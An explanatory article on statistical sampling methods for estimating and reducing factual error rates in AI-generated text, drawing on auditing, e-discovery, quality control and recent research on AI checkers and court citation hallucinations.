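She begins by listing every claim in the output, because a claim that isn't on the list can't be sampled. A computer then picks claims from the whole list. Reading only the opening pages could underestimate the error rate, because they may contain fewer errors than the rest, as the first sentences of GPT-4o's biographies did. She can check neighbouring claims together if that saves time, since the design effect is close to 1 when errors are scattered.

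Before she looks at any claims, she also fixes a *tolerable rate*, the highest error rate she could accept. The rule of three, turned round, then gives the number of clean checks she needs:

n = 3 / tolerable rate

She needs 300 clean checks for an error rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. She needs slightly fewer when the sample is a large part of the text. For a text with 10,000 claims, the formula from Aslam and colleagues gives 2,588 checks instead of 3,000. If she catches only 60% of the errors in her sample, she needs 500 clean checks for 1% instead of 300.

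A rule that allows no errors will often reject good text. If the true rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, 300 checks will find at least one error 45% of the time. She can reduce this risk by planning a larger sample with one or two errors allowed. In every row of the table, text with an error rate at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Checks for a limit of 1% | Checks for a limit of 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the limit |
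|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 87% |

She has to choose the row in advance. Suppose she plans for no errors, finds one in her 300 checks, and adds 175 more to try to meet the second row's condition. Text with a 1% error rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. With *anytime-valid* methods, the conclusions hold no matter when the reviewer stops. One such method, from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), combines human checks with the verdicts of AI judges.

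### Checking the most harmful claims first

A wrong drug dose does more damage than a wrong middle initial, but a simple random sample gives both the same chance of selection. Auditors have the same problem with large and small invoices, and they solve it with *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats each dollar in the account, rather than each entry, as a unit.

The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it to statisticians in 1963. An existing technique was to estimate an account's correct total by multiplying the average correct amount in the sample by the number of entries in the account. Two error-free samples could then give different estimates of the account's total error because their entries were for different amounts. Stringer thought all error-free samples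 of the same size should lead an auditor to the same conclusion.

To draw the sample, an auditor lists the entries, keeps a running total of their amounts, and picks dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point. She then checks the entry that contains each chosen dollar. The National Academies give an example with five entries of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100, which total $2,000 and are overstated by $30, $40, $60, $50 and $100, respectively. With two draws, the interval is $1,000. If the first draw is the 250th dollar, the second is the 1,250th, so she checks the $300 and $600 entries.

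For each one she calculates the *taint*, which is the error divided by the recorded amount. The estimate of the total error is

total recorded amount × average taint in the sample

Both entries have a taint of 10%, so her estimate is $200, while the true total is $280. If she had started at the 950th dollar, she would have drawn the $800 entry (5% taint) and the $100 entry (100% taint), and her estimate would have been $1,050. Over all possible starting points, her estimates average exactly $280.

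If every taint is zero, the rule of three applies to dollars, and the upper bound on the total error is 3/n of the recorded amount. For a $1 million account and 100 clean checks, the bound is $30,000. This assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its recorded amount.

For a text, the reviewer can replace dollars with points for the harm an error would do. Suppose 20 of a report's 1,000 claims are drug doses, and she gives each dose 50 points and every other claim one point. The total is 1,980 points, so 50 checks give a sampling interval of about 40 points. Each dose is worth more than that, so she will check all 20. She spends the remaining 30 checks on the other claims, and if these are clean too, she can put the possible harm at no more than about 98 points, or 5% of the total. With a simple random sample of 50, she would check only one dose on average. If every dose were wrong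 and everything else right, she would still find no errors 35% of the time.

In return, she learns less about the ordinary claims. Thirty clean checks limit their error rate to about 10%, compared with 6% for 50.

The method also works badly for understated entries. An invoice recorded at $10 that should say $10,000 has almost no chance of being selected, and an entry of zero has none, so the National Academies advise auditors to examine zero entries separately. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, recommends the method for accounts in which overstatements are more likely than understatements and few entries are wrong, for example less than 5%. In a text, the equivalent of the $10 invoice is a claim that looks unimportant but would do great harm if someone relied on it, so every claim should get at least a few points.

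Auditors also benefit because larger entries are wrong more often. Among 55 sets of accounts receivable (money that customers owe), the median error rate was 2.4% by entry but 4.0% by dollar. The researchers chose accounts with many errors, so these rates are probably higher than usual. The most consequential claims in AI text may not be wrong more often, but reviewers still have good reason to check them first, because errors there do more harm.

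### Using an AI checker's flags

Most teams can have a second model check the whole text and flag claims that may be wrong. These flags divide the text into two *strata*, parts that the reviewer can sample at different rates.

Suppose a text has 10,000 claims. The AI checker flags 1,000, of which 150 (15%) are wrong. It passes the other 9,000, of which 30 (0.33%) are wrong. The text therefore has 180 errors, a rate of 1.8%. The reviewer doesn't know these figures and can check 400 claims.

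She samples each stratum at random and weights each result by the stratum's share of the text:

estimate = W₁ × p̂₁ + W₂ × p̂₂

W₁ and W₂ are the shares, here 0.1 and 0.9, and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the error rates she finds. The estimate is right on average however she divides her checks, provided both strata get some. How she divides them affects the precision. If a stratum has the true error rate p and gets n checks, its contribution to the variance is

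W² × p(1 − p) / n

The total is smallest when each stratum's number of checks is in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as *Neyman allocation*. The calculation for the example is

flagged: 0.1 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.0357

unflagged: 0.9 × √(0.0033 × 0.9967) = 0.0519

The flagged claims should therefore get 0.0357/0.0876 of the 400 checks, or about 163, and the unflagged claims the other 237. The table compares this split with others.

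| How she divides 400 checks | Flagged | Unflagged | Simple random checks with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the number of claims in each stratum | 40 | 360 | 449 |
| By the number of errors in each stratum | 333 | 67 | 400 |
| Equally | 200 | 200 | 891 |
| Neyman allocation | 163 | 237 | 922 |

With the best allocation, her 400 checks give as precise an estimate as about 920 simple random ones. An equal split does almost as well here and needs no calculation.

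The split in the second row, which sends five sixths of the checks to the stratum with five sixths of the errors, is no better than ignoring the flags. Splitting checks in proportion to errors always gives a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the overall rate, exactly as for a simple random sample. With only 67 checks among the 9,000 claims in the other stratum, she would find none of the 30 errors there about 80% of the time.

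The best allocation also depends on error rates she can only guess in advance. If 3% of the unflagged claims turned out to be wrong instead of 0.33%, the split of 163 and 237 would be as precise as 375 simple random checks, fewer than the 400 she made. Splitting the checks in proportion to the number of claims in each group would be as precise as 413.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same danger in real data. They took collections of AI answers that people had already judged, hid the judgements, and tested how well different designs estimated the overall result from a sample. Unequal allocation gave the largest improvements in some collections but worsened the estimates in others, where human judgements varied even though the automatic scores were confident. They recommend starting with the safest design, which divides the answers by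 automatic score and samples each group in proportion to its size.

This works even with inaccurate flags, as long as they separate groups with different error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues showed this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), using the confidence that models report in their own answers, which was often much too high. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by stated confidence and simulated thousands of audits with 200 human checks each. The estimates of the model's accuracy, which was 80.5%, had almost no bias. With checks allocated in proportion to group size, the estimates were typically off by 2.46 percentage points, and Neyman allocation reduced this only to 2.41.

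An equal split did much worse than either in that test, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because it put many checks into groups containing few answers. The advantage of Neyman allocation is also smaller when errors are common. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.3 at an error rate of 10% and 0.5 at 50%, so differences within that range hardly affect the allocation. But the factor is only 0.06 at 0.33%, which is why a checker that isolates most of the errors can be useful when errors are rare.

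### Weighting the results

A reviewer who follows the Neyman allocation in the example will find about 24 errors in the flagged sample and one in the other sample. Dividing 25 by 400 gives an error rate of 6.3%, more than three times the true 1.8%. She must weight the results because she deliberately oversampled the flagged group, where errors were more common.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much the choice of sample can affect a measurement. Crayton tested an automatic scorer that labels answers in which a model makes unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. In one prompt condition, the scorer's *precision* (the share of its positive labels that were correct) was 0.667 in an audit full of difficult cases and 0.958 in a representative sample. The size of the gap is uncertain because the second figure rests on only 24 labels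 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.99) and another language model, not people, supplied the reference labels. But even if both figures were exact, an audit of difficult cases would be the wrong way to estimate the scorer's ordinary precision.

The general remedy, the *Horvitz-Thompson* estimator, is to count each checked unit as 1/π units, where π is its chance of selection. In the example, each flagged claim in the sample counts as about six claims, and each unflagged one as 38.

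In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) applied these weights to a test of whether models can detect money laundering in synthetic bank transactions. Only 0.12% of about a million transactions were illicit, so the team kept all of those and sampled two legitimate transactions for each one. A program that called every transaction illicit would have a precision of 33.3% on this subset without the weights and 0.123% with them, the same as on the full set.

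Nitarach and colleagues could keep every illicit transaction because they already knew which ones were illicit. Someone checking AI text doesn't know where the errors are, so her estimate can depend heavily on whether she finds one or two. In the example, she has a 45% chance of finding no errors among the 237 unflagged claims she checks, which would make her estimate about 1.5%. Finding one would raise it to about 1.9%, and finding two would raise it to 2.3%. If she finds none, she should use the rule of three for the unflagged claims, which gives an upper bound of 3/237, or about 114 errors among all 9,000.

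This problem becomes severe at very low rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured failures in computer code that occurred as rarely as a few times in 100,000. Direct sampling usually found no failures with as many labels as the paper's own method used. That method samples under conditions that make failures more common, then reweights the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. When the failures it provoked differed from those in ordinary use, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because they depended on a single rare failure.

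### Errors that the checker passes

If the reviewer checked only the 1,000 flagged claims and corrected every error in them, she would leave 30 of the 180 errors in the text and have no evidence that they existed. Flagged claims are wrong 45 times as often as unflagged ones, but an AI checker can easily pass a claim that is wrong because of an error it shares with the model that wrote it.

Lawyers have a standard test for this. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. Software now picks out the likely ones from millions of emails and files, and lawyers review those and leave the rest in a discard pile. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes the *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile. The share of relevant documents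 in the sample estimates the *elusion rate*, the share of relevant documents in the whole pile. In the example, the discard pile is the 9,000 unflagged claims, and their elusion rate is 0.33%.

A low elusion rate doesn't prove that the checker found most of the errors. In the example, it found 150 of 180, or 83%, a share known as its *recall*. If the flagged claims had contained only 30 errors, the elusion rate would be the same, but recall would be 50%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents lawyers have reviewed. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, offers one test that samples only the discard pile and another that samples the entire project to estimate recall as well.

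Samples in this field may aim for a margin of error of five percentage points, which takes about 385 documents. Five percent of 9,000 claims is 450, two and a half times the number of errors in the whole text. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, so a sample of 385 with no errors supports a tighter upper limit of 0.8% on the error rate. That limit still allows for about 70 errors in the text.

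People who don't sample what they discard can be badly wrong about how much they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, when they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack observe that people often mistake such high precision for a sign of high recall.

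They also point out that recall shrinks with every stage of a search. If keywords find 85% of the relevant documents, software picks out 85% of those, and reviewers recognise 85% of what the software shows them, the final recall is 61%. Similarly, if a checker flags 83% of the errors and a reviewer catches 60% of those, about half of all the errors are removed.

### Correcting the checker's verdicts

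A checker that has judged all 10,000 claims has also produced an estimate of the error rate, though a bad one. It flagged 10%, and the true rate is 1.8%. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses a random sample of human checks to correct such an estimate:

estimate = share the checker flags − average of (flag − human verdict) in the sample

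A flag from the checker and a human verdict of "wrong" each count as 1, while no flag and a verdict of "right" count as 0. The checker wrongly flagged 850 claims and missed 30 errors, so its scores exceed the human scores by an average of (850 − 30)/10,000, or 8.2%. Subtracting this from the 10% flag rate gives an error rate of 1.8%. Auditors use the same arithmetic when they correct an account's recorded total by the average error in a sample of its entries.

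The method doesn't require an accurate checker, because the human checks remove its bias. But a poor checker makes the result less precise. The 95% margin of error for this text is

±1.96 × √(variance of (flag − human verdict) / n)

With 400 checks, the margin of error is ±2.8 percentage points. If the reviewer ignored the checker and counted the errors in her random sample, the margin would be ±1.3 points. Because false flags are far more common than the errors she wants to measure, the corrected estimate from 400 checks is only about as precise as a direct count from 87.

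She can avoid this loss by giving the flags less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every flag by a number λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, and with a suitable λ the variance is no larger than without the checker. The best λ in the example is 0.147, the difference between the two strata's error rates. It makes 400 checks as precise as 449 without the checker, the same gain as dividing the checks between the strata in proportion to size.

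The two results agree because both methods use the same information, so a reviewer who has already stratified by flag gains nothing from also correcting by flag. When Liu and colleagues used ten groups based on detailed scores instead of a single flag, the best correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in their main tests. Correction can add more when the checker's quality differs between parts of the text. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) combines correction with stratified sampling for such cases.

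Another approach is to use the checker's uncertainty to decide which claims people should check. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give each claim its own chance of selection π, which is higher where the model is less sure. The estimate is the average, over all claims, of

f + (y − f) × ξ/π

Here f is the model's prediction, y is the human verdict, and ξ is 1 if a person checked the claim and 0 if not. In the paper's experiments on survey, census and biology data, the method saved over 80% of the checks that classical methods needed.

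Rare errors are harder to handle. For yes-or-no questions, the paper's basic rule sets π in proportion to the probability of the less likely answer. Even if the checker knew the exact error rates in the example, this rule would assign 333 checks to the flagged claims and 67 to the others, the split that gained nothing in the table.

Poor uncertainty scores can also make estimates very noisy, according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), which proposes a more cautious version of the method. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also describe the original method as brittle and instead learn from data how to turn the scores into chances of selection. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, their adaptation of the cautious version beat ordinary random selection for 18 of 19 AI systems, but it beat simple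 stratification in proportion to size for only four.

A team might also prefer to measure the checker once and then let it work alone. If s is the share of right claims that the checker passes and a is the share of wrong claims that it passes, then it passes a share q of all claims, where θ is the share that are right:

q = s × θ + a × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

In the example, s is 91.3%, a is 16.7% and q is 90%, which correctly gives θ = 98.2%. People still have to check enough claims to establish s and a, and small errors in s matter a lot when nearly all claims are right.

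Choi and colleagues compared this method with having people check a random sample of answers. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of writer and judge. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the AI judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did so in none. Even these savings depend on measuring the judge with the right mix of correct and incorrect answers, and the team doesn't know in advance which are which.

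A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as direct sampling. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of a small Llama model's answers correctly, and using it reduced the number of checks by about 31%. The cost of running the judge reduces these savings. Across the six successful pairs, the cost per human check above which the judge saved money ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

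By the same formula, relying on the checker's corrected verdicts for the 10,000 claims would take about eight times as many human checks as direct sampling, even though the checker is right about 91% of them. When errors are rare, this method saves work only if the checker's rate of false flags is lower, roughly, than the error rate. Here the false-flag rate is 8.7% and the error rate is 1.8%. Yet the same flags more than double the value of 400 checks when the reviewer uses them to divide the text into strata.

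She is also better protected against a bad checker if people keep checking a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* tested AI judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or all failed together on about 8% of the cases. The conclusions stayed valid in all three tests because they were based on the random human checks.

### Noticing a change in the rate

All these designs measure the rate in one body of text. A company that publishes AI reports every week also wants to know when the rate changes, for example because a vendor has replaced the model.

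Suppose a team checks 50 random claims a week, and its records show that 0.5% of claims are wrong. About 78% of weekly samples will contain no errors. If the error rate rises to 2%, 36% will still contain none, so a chart of weekly errors would show mostly zeros and ones at either rate. When errors are this rare, plotting the number of checks from one error to the next is more informative. That number averages 1/p, where p is the error rate, so it would fall from 200 to 50.

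If errors are scattered, the chance that the next error comes within k checks is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The company can use this formula to set its alarm. A gap of two checks or fewer before the next error would be a reasonable warning sign, because only 1% of gaps are that short at an error rate of 0.5%. But it would be a weak one, because only 4% are that short even at a rate of 2%.

Adding up several gaps between errors works better. At the old rate, three more errors would also occur within 87 checks of the last one about 1% of the time. At a 2% error rate, they would do so about 25% of the time. The company would probably still need a few hundred checks, or several weeks, to notice that the rate had quadrupled. It could shorten the delay by checking more claims each week or by accepting more false alarms.

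At the old error rate, there is only a 1% chance of 919 correct claims in a row. A gap that long between errors might mean that the model has improved or that the reviewer has stopped noticing errors. Planting a few known errors would help to tell which.

The reviewer has to plot the claims on the chart in the random order the computer drew them. If the reviewer plots them in page order, one misread table could produce several errors in a row and set off the alarm even though the overall rate hasn't changed.

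### Searching around each error

*Adaptive cluster sampling* formalises the editor's habit of checking the text around a mistake. The reviewer checks a random sample of claims. When she finds an error, she checks the claims on either side of it, continuing in each direction until she reaches a correct one. The method suits things that are rare but occur in groups, such as a bird species that nests in colonies.

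Suppose a 1,000-claim report has 20 errors, and a reviewer checks 50 claims at random, then checks the neighbours of any error she finds. If the 20 errors are all next to one another, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one in the random sample, and about 20 more checks will then find the rest. On average she finds 13 errors, compared with one from the random sample alone. If the errors are scattered, she still finds one on average in the random sample, but each of its two neighbours has only about a 2% chance of being wrong, so checking them is no better than checking any two other claims in the report.

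The extra checks don't improve her estimate of the error rate either. She can't just add them to the sample, because when errors cluster, this would count too many claims from bad passages. The standard estimator instead replaces each claim in the original sample with the average of its group, meaning the unbroken run of errors it belongs to. A correct claim is a group of one. If no two errors are adjacent, every wrong claim is also a group of one, and the estimate is the same as it would be without checking neighbours.

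The neighbours on the page may also be the wrong claims to check, as in the earlier example of the misread crores. If a reviewer can name a likely cause of an error, they can treat all the claims that share that cause as neighbours, and the method then works even though the errors are scattered over the pages.

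## What works when a single missed error matters?

Measuring an error rate doesn't correct the errors in text a reviewer hasn't read. If one wrong drug dose or one invented court case could do serious harm, the reviewer also has to decide how much of the text to check. Deming advised checking everything or nothing, depending on how much a check and a missed error each cost.

### The all-or-none rule

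SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), an issue of a quality-control newsletter, explains the rule as Deming gave it in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the error rate, k₁ the cost of checking one unit and k₂ the cost of missing one error. If a reviewer checks a share s of the units at random and finds every error among them, the average cost per unit is

s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂ = p × k₂ + s × (k₁ − p × k₂)

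The cost changes linearly as s goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at either 0 or 1. She should check everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂, because each check then saves more than it costs, and nothing if p is smaller. She can't do better by using her first results to choose what to check next, because by Mood's theorem, when errors are independent and occur at a known rate, finding some doesn't help her locate the others.

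Suppose a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $500. The threshold error rate is then $2/$500, or 0.4%. If the 1,000-claim report has 20 errors, a rate of 2%, checking everything costs $2,000, checking nothing costs $10,000, and checking half costs $6,000. If it has only two errors, leaving them in costs $1,000, half the price of a full check.

The newsletter repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each incoming circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so its threshold was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, which wasted nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. An error rate of 0.1% was enough to justify checking every transaction.

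Deming assumed that the inspector deals with only one kind of part and has spares to replace the bad ones. He also assumed that the factory tests the final product, which fails if the part is bad and passes if it is good. Most of these assumptions fail for text. Text contains many kinds of claims, and a reviewer needs a separate threshold for each. If a wrong drug dose costs 50,000 instead of 500, she should check every dose even at an error rate of one in 20,000. A report also has no equivalent of the final test. A reader may discover a wrong claim only after acting on it, or never, so k₂ has to be an average over these outcomes.

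She will also miss some errors. If she catches a share c of them, a check saves only c × p × k₂ on average, and the threshold rises to k₁/(c × k₂). At a catch rate of 60%, the threshold would be 0.67% instead of 0.4%.

The rule also needs a stable error rate. Papadakis, who analysed factory cases in 1985, says it is critical that control charts monitor the process and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. So even when the rule calls for no inspection, some is still needed to notice a change. In his cases, full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted to improve the process until inspection could stop, but several of the factories had not managed this after a long time and had to continue full inspection indefinitely.

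A reviewer needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold before she stops checking. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.4% takes 750 checks that find no errors. She can collect these over many reports from the same model. If she has only one report of 1,000 claims, ruling out four or more errors with 95% confidence takes 527 clean checks, which is more than half the work of checking everything.

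### Making each check cheaper

Cheaper checks also lower the threshold. If a check costs 0.2 instead of 2, a full check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.04%.

Having the model attach the supporting passage to each claim reduces the reviewer's work, because she can compare two pieces of text instead of searching for a source. She still has to make the comparison, because models can make errors even when they have the source text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering produced false content at rates of 17% to 33%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given.

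Where an exact rule exists, a program can test every unit at almost no cost. It can check whether a cited case exists, whether the quoted words appear in the source, or whether a column adds up. These tests catch only the errors the rule covers, and they can raise many false alarms. GauntletScore, a commercial fact-checking system, includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, that rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

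The rest of that test gives recent catch rates for AI checkers. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells the system, ran it on 29,320 claims from 11 public datasets. People had already marked whether a source document supported each claim. The system first asks two fast models, Readers A and B, questions about each claim. If either is not confident that the source supports the claim, the system consults Reader C, a slower general-purpose model. The table applies the average rates to a report with 20 wrong claims and 980 correct ones.

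| Checker | Errors it catches | Correct claims it wrongly flags | Flags in the report | Errors it leaves unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 67% | 11% | 13 errors, 107 correct claims | 7 |
| Reader C alone (2,992 claims only) | 80% | 20% | 16 errors, 199 correct claims | 4 |
| All three combined | 77% | 18% | 15 errors, 177 correct claims | 5 |

A reviewer who used the combined system would look up about 193 flagged claims instead of 1,000. With the costs above, and ignoring the price of the system, the lookups would cost 386 and the missed errors about 2,280, for a total of about 2,670. A person who reviewed all 1,000 claims would have to catch more than 93% of the errors to bring the total cost lower, even though the system misses almost a quarter of them. This assumes that the reviewer judges every flagged claim correctly.

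The catch rates behind these averages also vary widely. The combined system caught 93% of the unsupported claims in a set of Wikipedia citations, but only 58% in a set of news articles with summaries several sentences long, where Reader A caught 37%. Hobbs and Hinson describe the typical error in the news set as one wrong detail in a mostly correct summary, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. This is the kind of scattered error that worries a reviewer most. Reading the summary one sentence at a time helped isolate such details, so a reviewer should split a text into small units before giving it to a checker. The news set had only 57 unsupported claims, so its catch rates are uncertain. The test also doesn't cover whether the source documents are correct.

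A reviewer can also use such checkers to decide which claims to skip. Readers A and B both confidently classified 5,911 of the claims as supported by the source, and 74 of those were not. That is an error rate of 1.3%, compared with 22% over the whole collection. If the two models performed the same way on the 1,000-claim report, they would jointly clear about 250 correct claims and 0.2 wrong ones. The error rate in that group would be under 0.1%, below the 0.4% threshold, so by Deming's rule the reviewer could leave the group unchecked.

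### What remains after a full check

Checking every unit still leaves the errors the checker fails to recognise. If a report has 20 errors and a checker catches 90% of them, two remain. A second checker with the same catch rate would leave 0.2 on average, but only if its misses are independent of the first one's. If it misses half of the errors the first one missed, one remains. The figures in the table apply only if a person corrects every error a checker finds.

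| Checks applied to 20 errors | Errors left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| One checker that catches 90% | 2 | 12% |
| A second that catches 90% of what the first missed | 0.2 | 82% |
| A second that catches only 50% of what the first missed | 1 | 36% |
| Two independent checkers that each catch 77% | 1.1 | 34% |

The second checker's value therefore depends mainly on what share of the first checker's missed errors it catches. That share may be far lower than its overall catch rate, since different models often give the same wrong answers. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test on 495 claims in which two checkers of different types were about equally accurate but made different errors. Together, such a pair should miss fewer errors than two similar models.

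Deming's rule also applies to deciding whether another pass is worth the money. After the first check, the two errors left in the report would cost 1,000 if nobody found them. A second human pass over all the claims would cost 2,000, so it isn't worthwhile. An AI pass would cost 50 at 0.05 per claim, plus about 350 for looking up its false alarms if it wrongly flags 18% of the correct claims. Catching one of the two errors would save 500, so the AI pass would just pay for itself. If a missed error cost 50,000, both passes would be well worth their price.

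### Estimating how many errors are left

Two reviewers who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biologists who count fish by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the errors, her 10 errors imply a total of

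12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they have found 14 different errors, so about one is left. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. One fewer error in common would raise the estimate to about two, and one more would lower it to near zero.

The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to catch. Suppose a text has ten easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 11 × 11 / 8.5, or 14.2. Together they have found 13.5, so the estimate implies that fewer than one is left, when 6.5 are. The overlap is large because both reviewers found most of the easy errors. This bias matters for AI text because fluent false statements are likely to be hard for everyone to catch. Pairing reviewers who work differently,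 such as a person and a program, should reduce it.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of errors. This happens when one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on quotations, because they will find few of the same errors.

Planting known errors measures a catch rate more directly. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, her catch rate is about 80% and the text probably had 15 real errors. Ten planted errors are too few for a firm figure, though, because finding eight is consistent with a catch rate from 44% to 97%, which would put the number of real errors between 12 and 27. Whoever plants the errors also needs a list of them, so that all of them can be removed before publication.

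Planted errors are useful only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 91% of the unsupported claims in one large dataset but 58% in the news summaries. Suppose a reviewer measured the system's catch rate with planted errors like those in the large dataset, then used the system to check summaries with 20 real errors. It would find about 11.6 of them, and dividing by 91% would give an estimated total of 12.7. The reviewer would think about one error was left when there were more than eight. Errors that reviewers have already confirmed in the model's past output make better test material than invented ones, but they leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

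### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc proposed a way to limit the chance of accepting a false claim without reading the whole argument for it. An LLM makes a claim, and a person asks the LLM for the evidence on one detail at a time, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it once enough checks have passed.

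The paper's main example is checking an LLM's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she draws one of the J requirements at random and compares the LLM's answer with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, her chance of drawing a requirement that fails is at least 1/J, whatever the LLM's answer is. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

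The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out a check correctly with a probability of at least c, the limit becomes

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this chance never exceeds δ, however the LLM adapts its answers and whenever she stops. For a constant q̄, the number of passes she needs is

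ln(1/δ) / ln(1/q̄)

Isolated errors still take many passes to find. With 100 requirements, perfect checks and δ at 5%, she needs 299 passes, while checking every requirement once would take about a third of the time. The rule of three gives about the same figure, since one bad requirement in 100 is an error rate of 1%. If she knew that any faulty schedule would break at least ten requirements, 29 passes would be enough, but that means knowing that errors come in groups.

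A long review can also lead the organiser to reject good work. If she carries out 99% of her checks correctly, she needs 302 passes. Even if the LLM always answers properly, her chance of accepting a flawless schedule could then be as low as 0.99^302, or about 5%. It may be higher, because some of her mistakes will still let the check pass.

Random checks save work when a single error would make many of the possible checks fail. To test the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply it by a random list of zeros and ones, then compare the result with what they get by multiplying the list by each original table in turn. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong, so five checks with new random lists reduce the chance of accepting it to at most 1 in 32. In a similar example, using assumed figures for how hard each check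 is for a person, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five small checks meet their targets, while multiplying the tables by hand with the same total effort does not.

Separate facts in a report don't have this property, because a wrong date in one sentence doesn't change the others. Zhang and colleagues also let the reviewer follow her suspicions in some rounds, as long as other rounds remain random. If half are random, she needs about twice as many rounds in total. So far they have tested the approach only with a second LLM as the reviewer. Answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

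### Court filings

Courts have moved towards checking everything. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material, typically citations. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries on 12 November 2026. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reported just over 2,046 in September, including 1,397 in the United States.

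Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin has found fewer AI hallucination cases this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. This must mean fewer new cases, since a running total can't fall. In Canada, at least, new cases are still increasing. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) counts eight decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations the courts missed.

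Two American cases from Hobbs and Hinson's paper show why sampling would protect some lawyers and not others. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, eight of the nine citations that a firm's AI tool produced were fictitious, so checking any two would have exposed the problem. In California, a court fined a lawyer $5,000 over one citation to a nonexistent case. If a brief cites 40 authorities and one is invented, a random check of ten will miss it 75% of the time.

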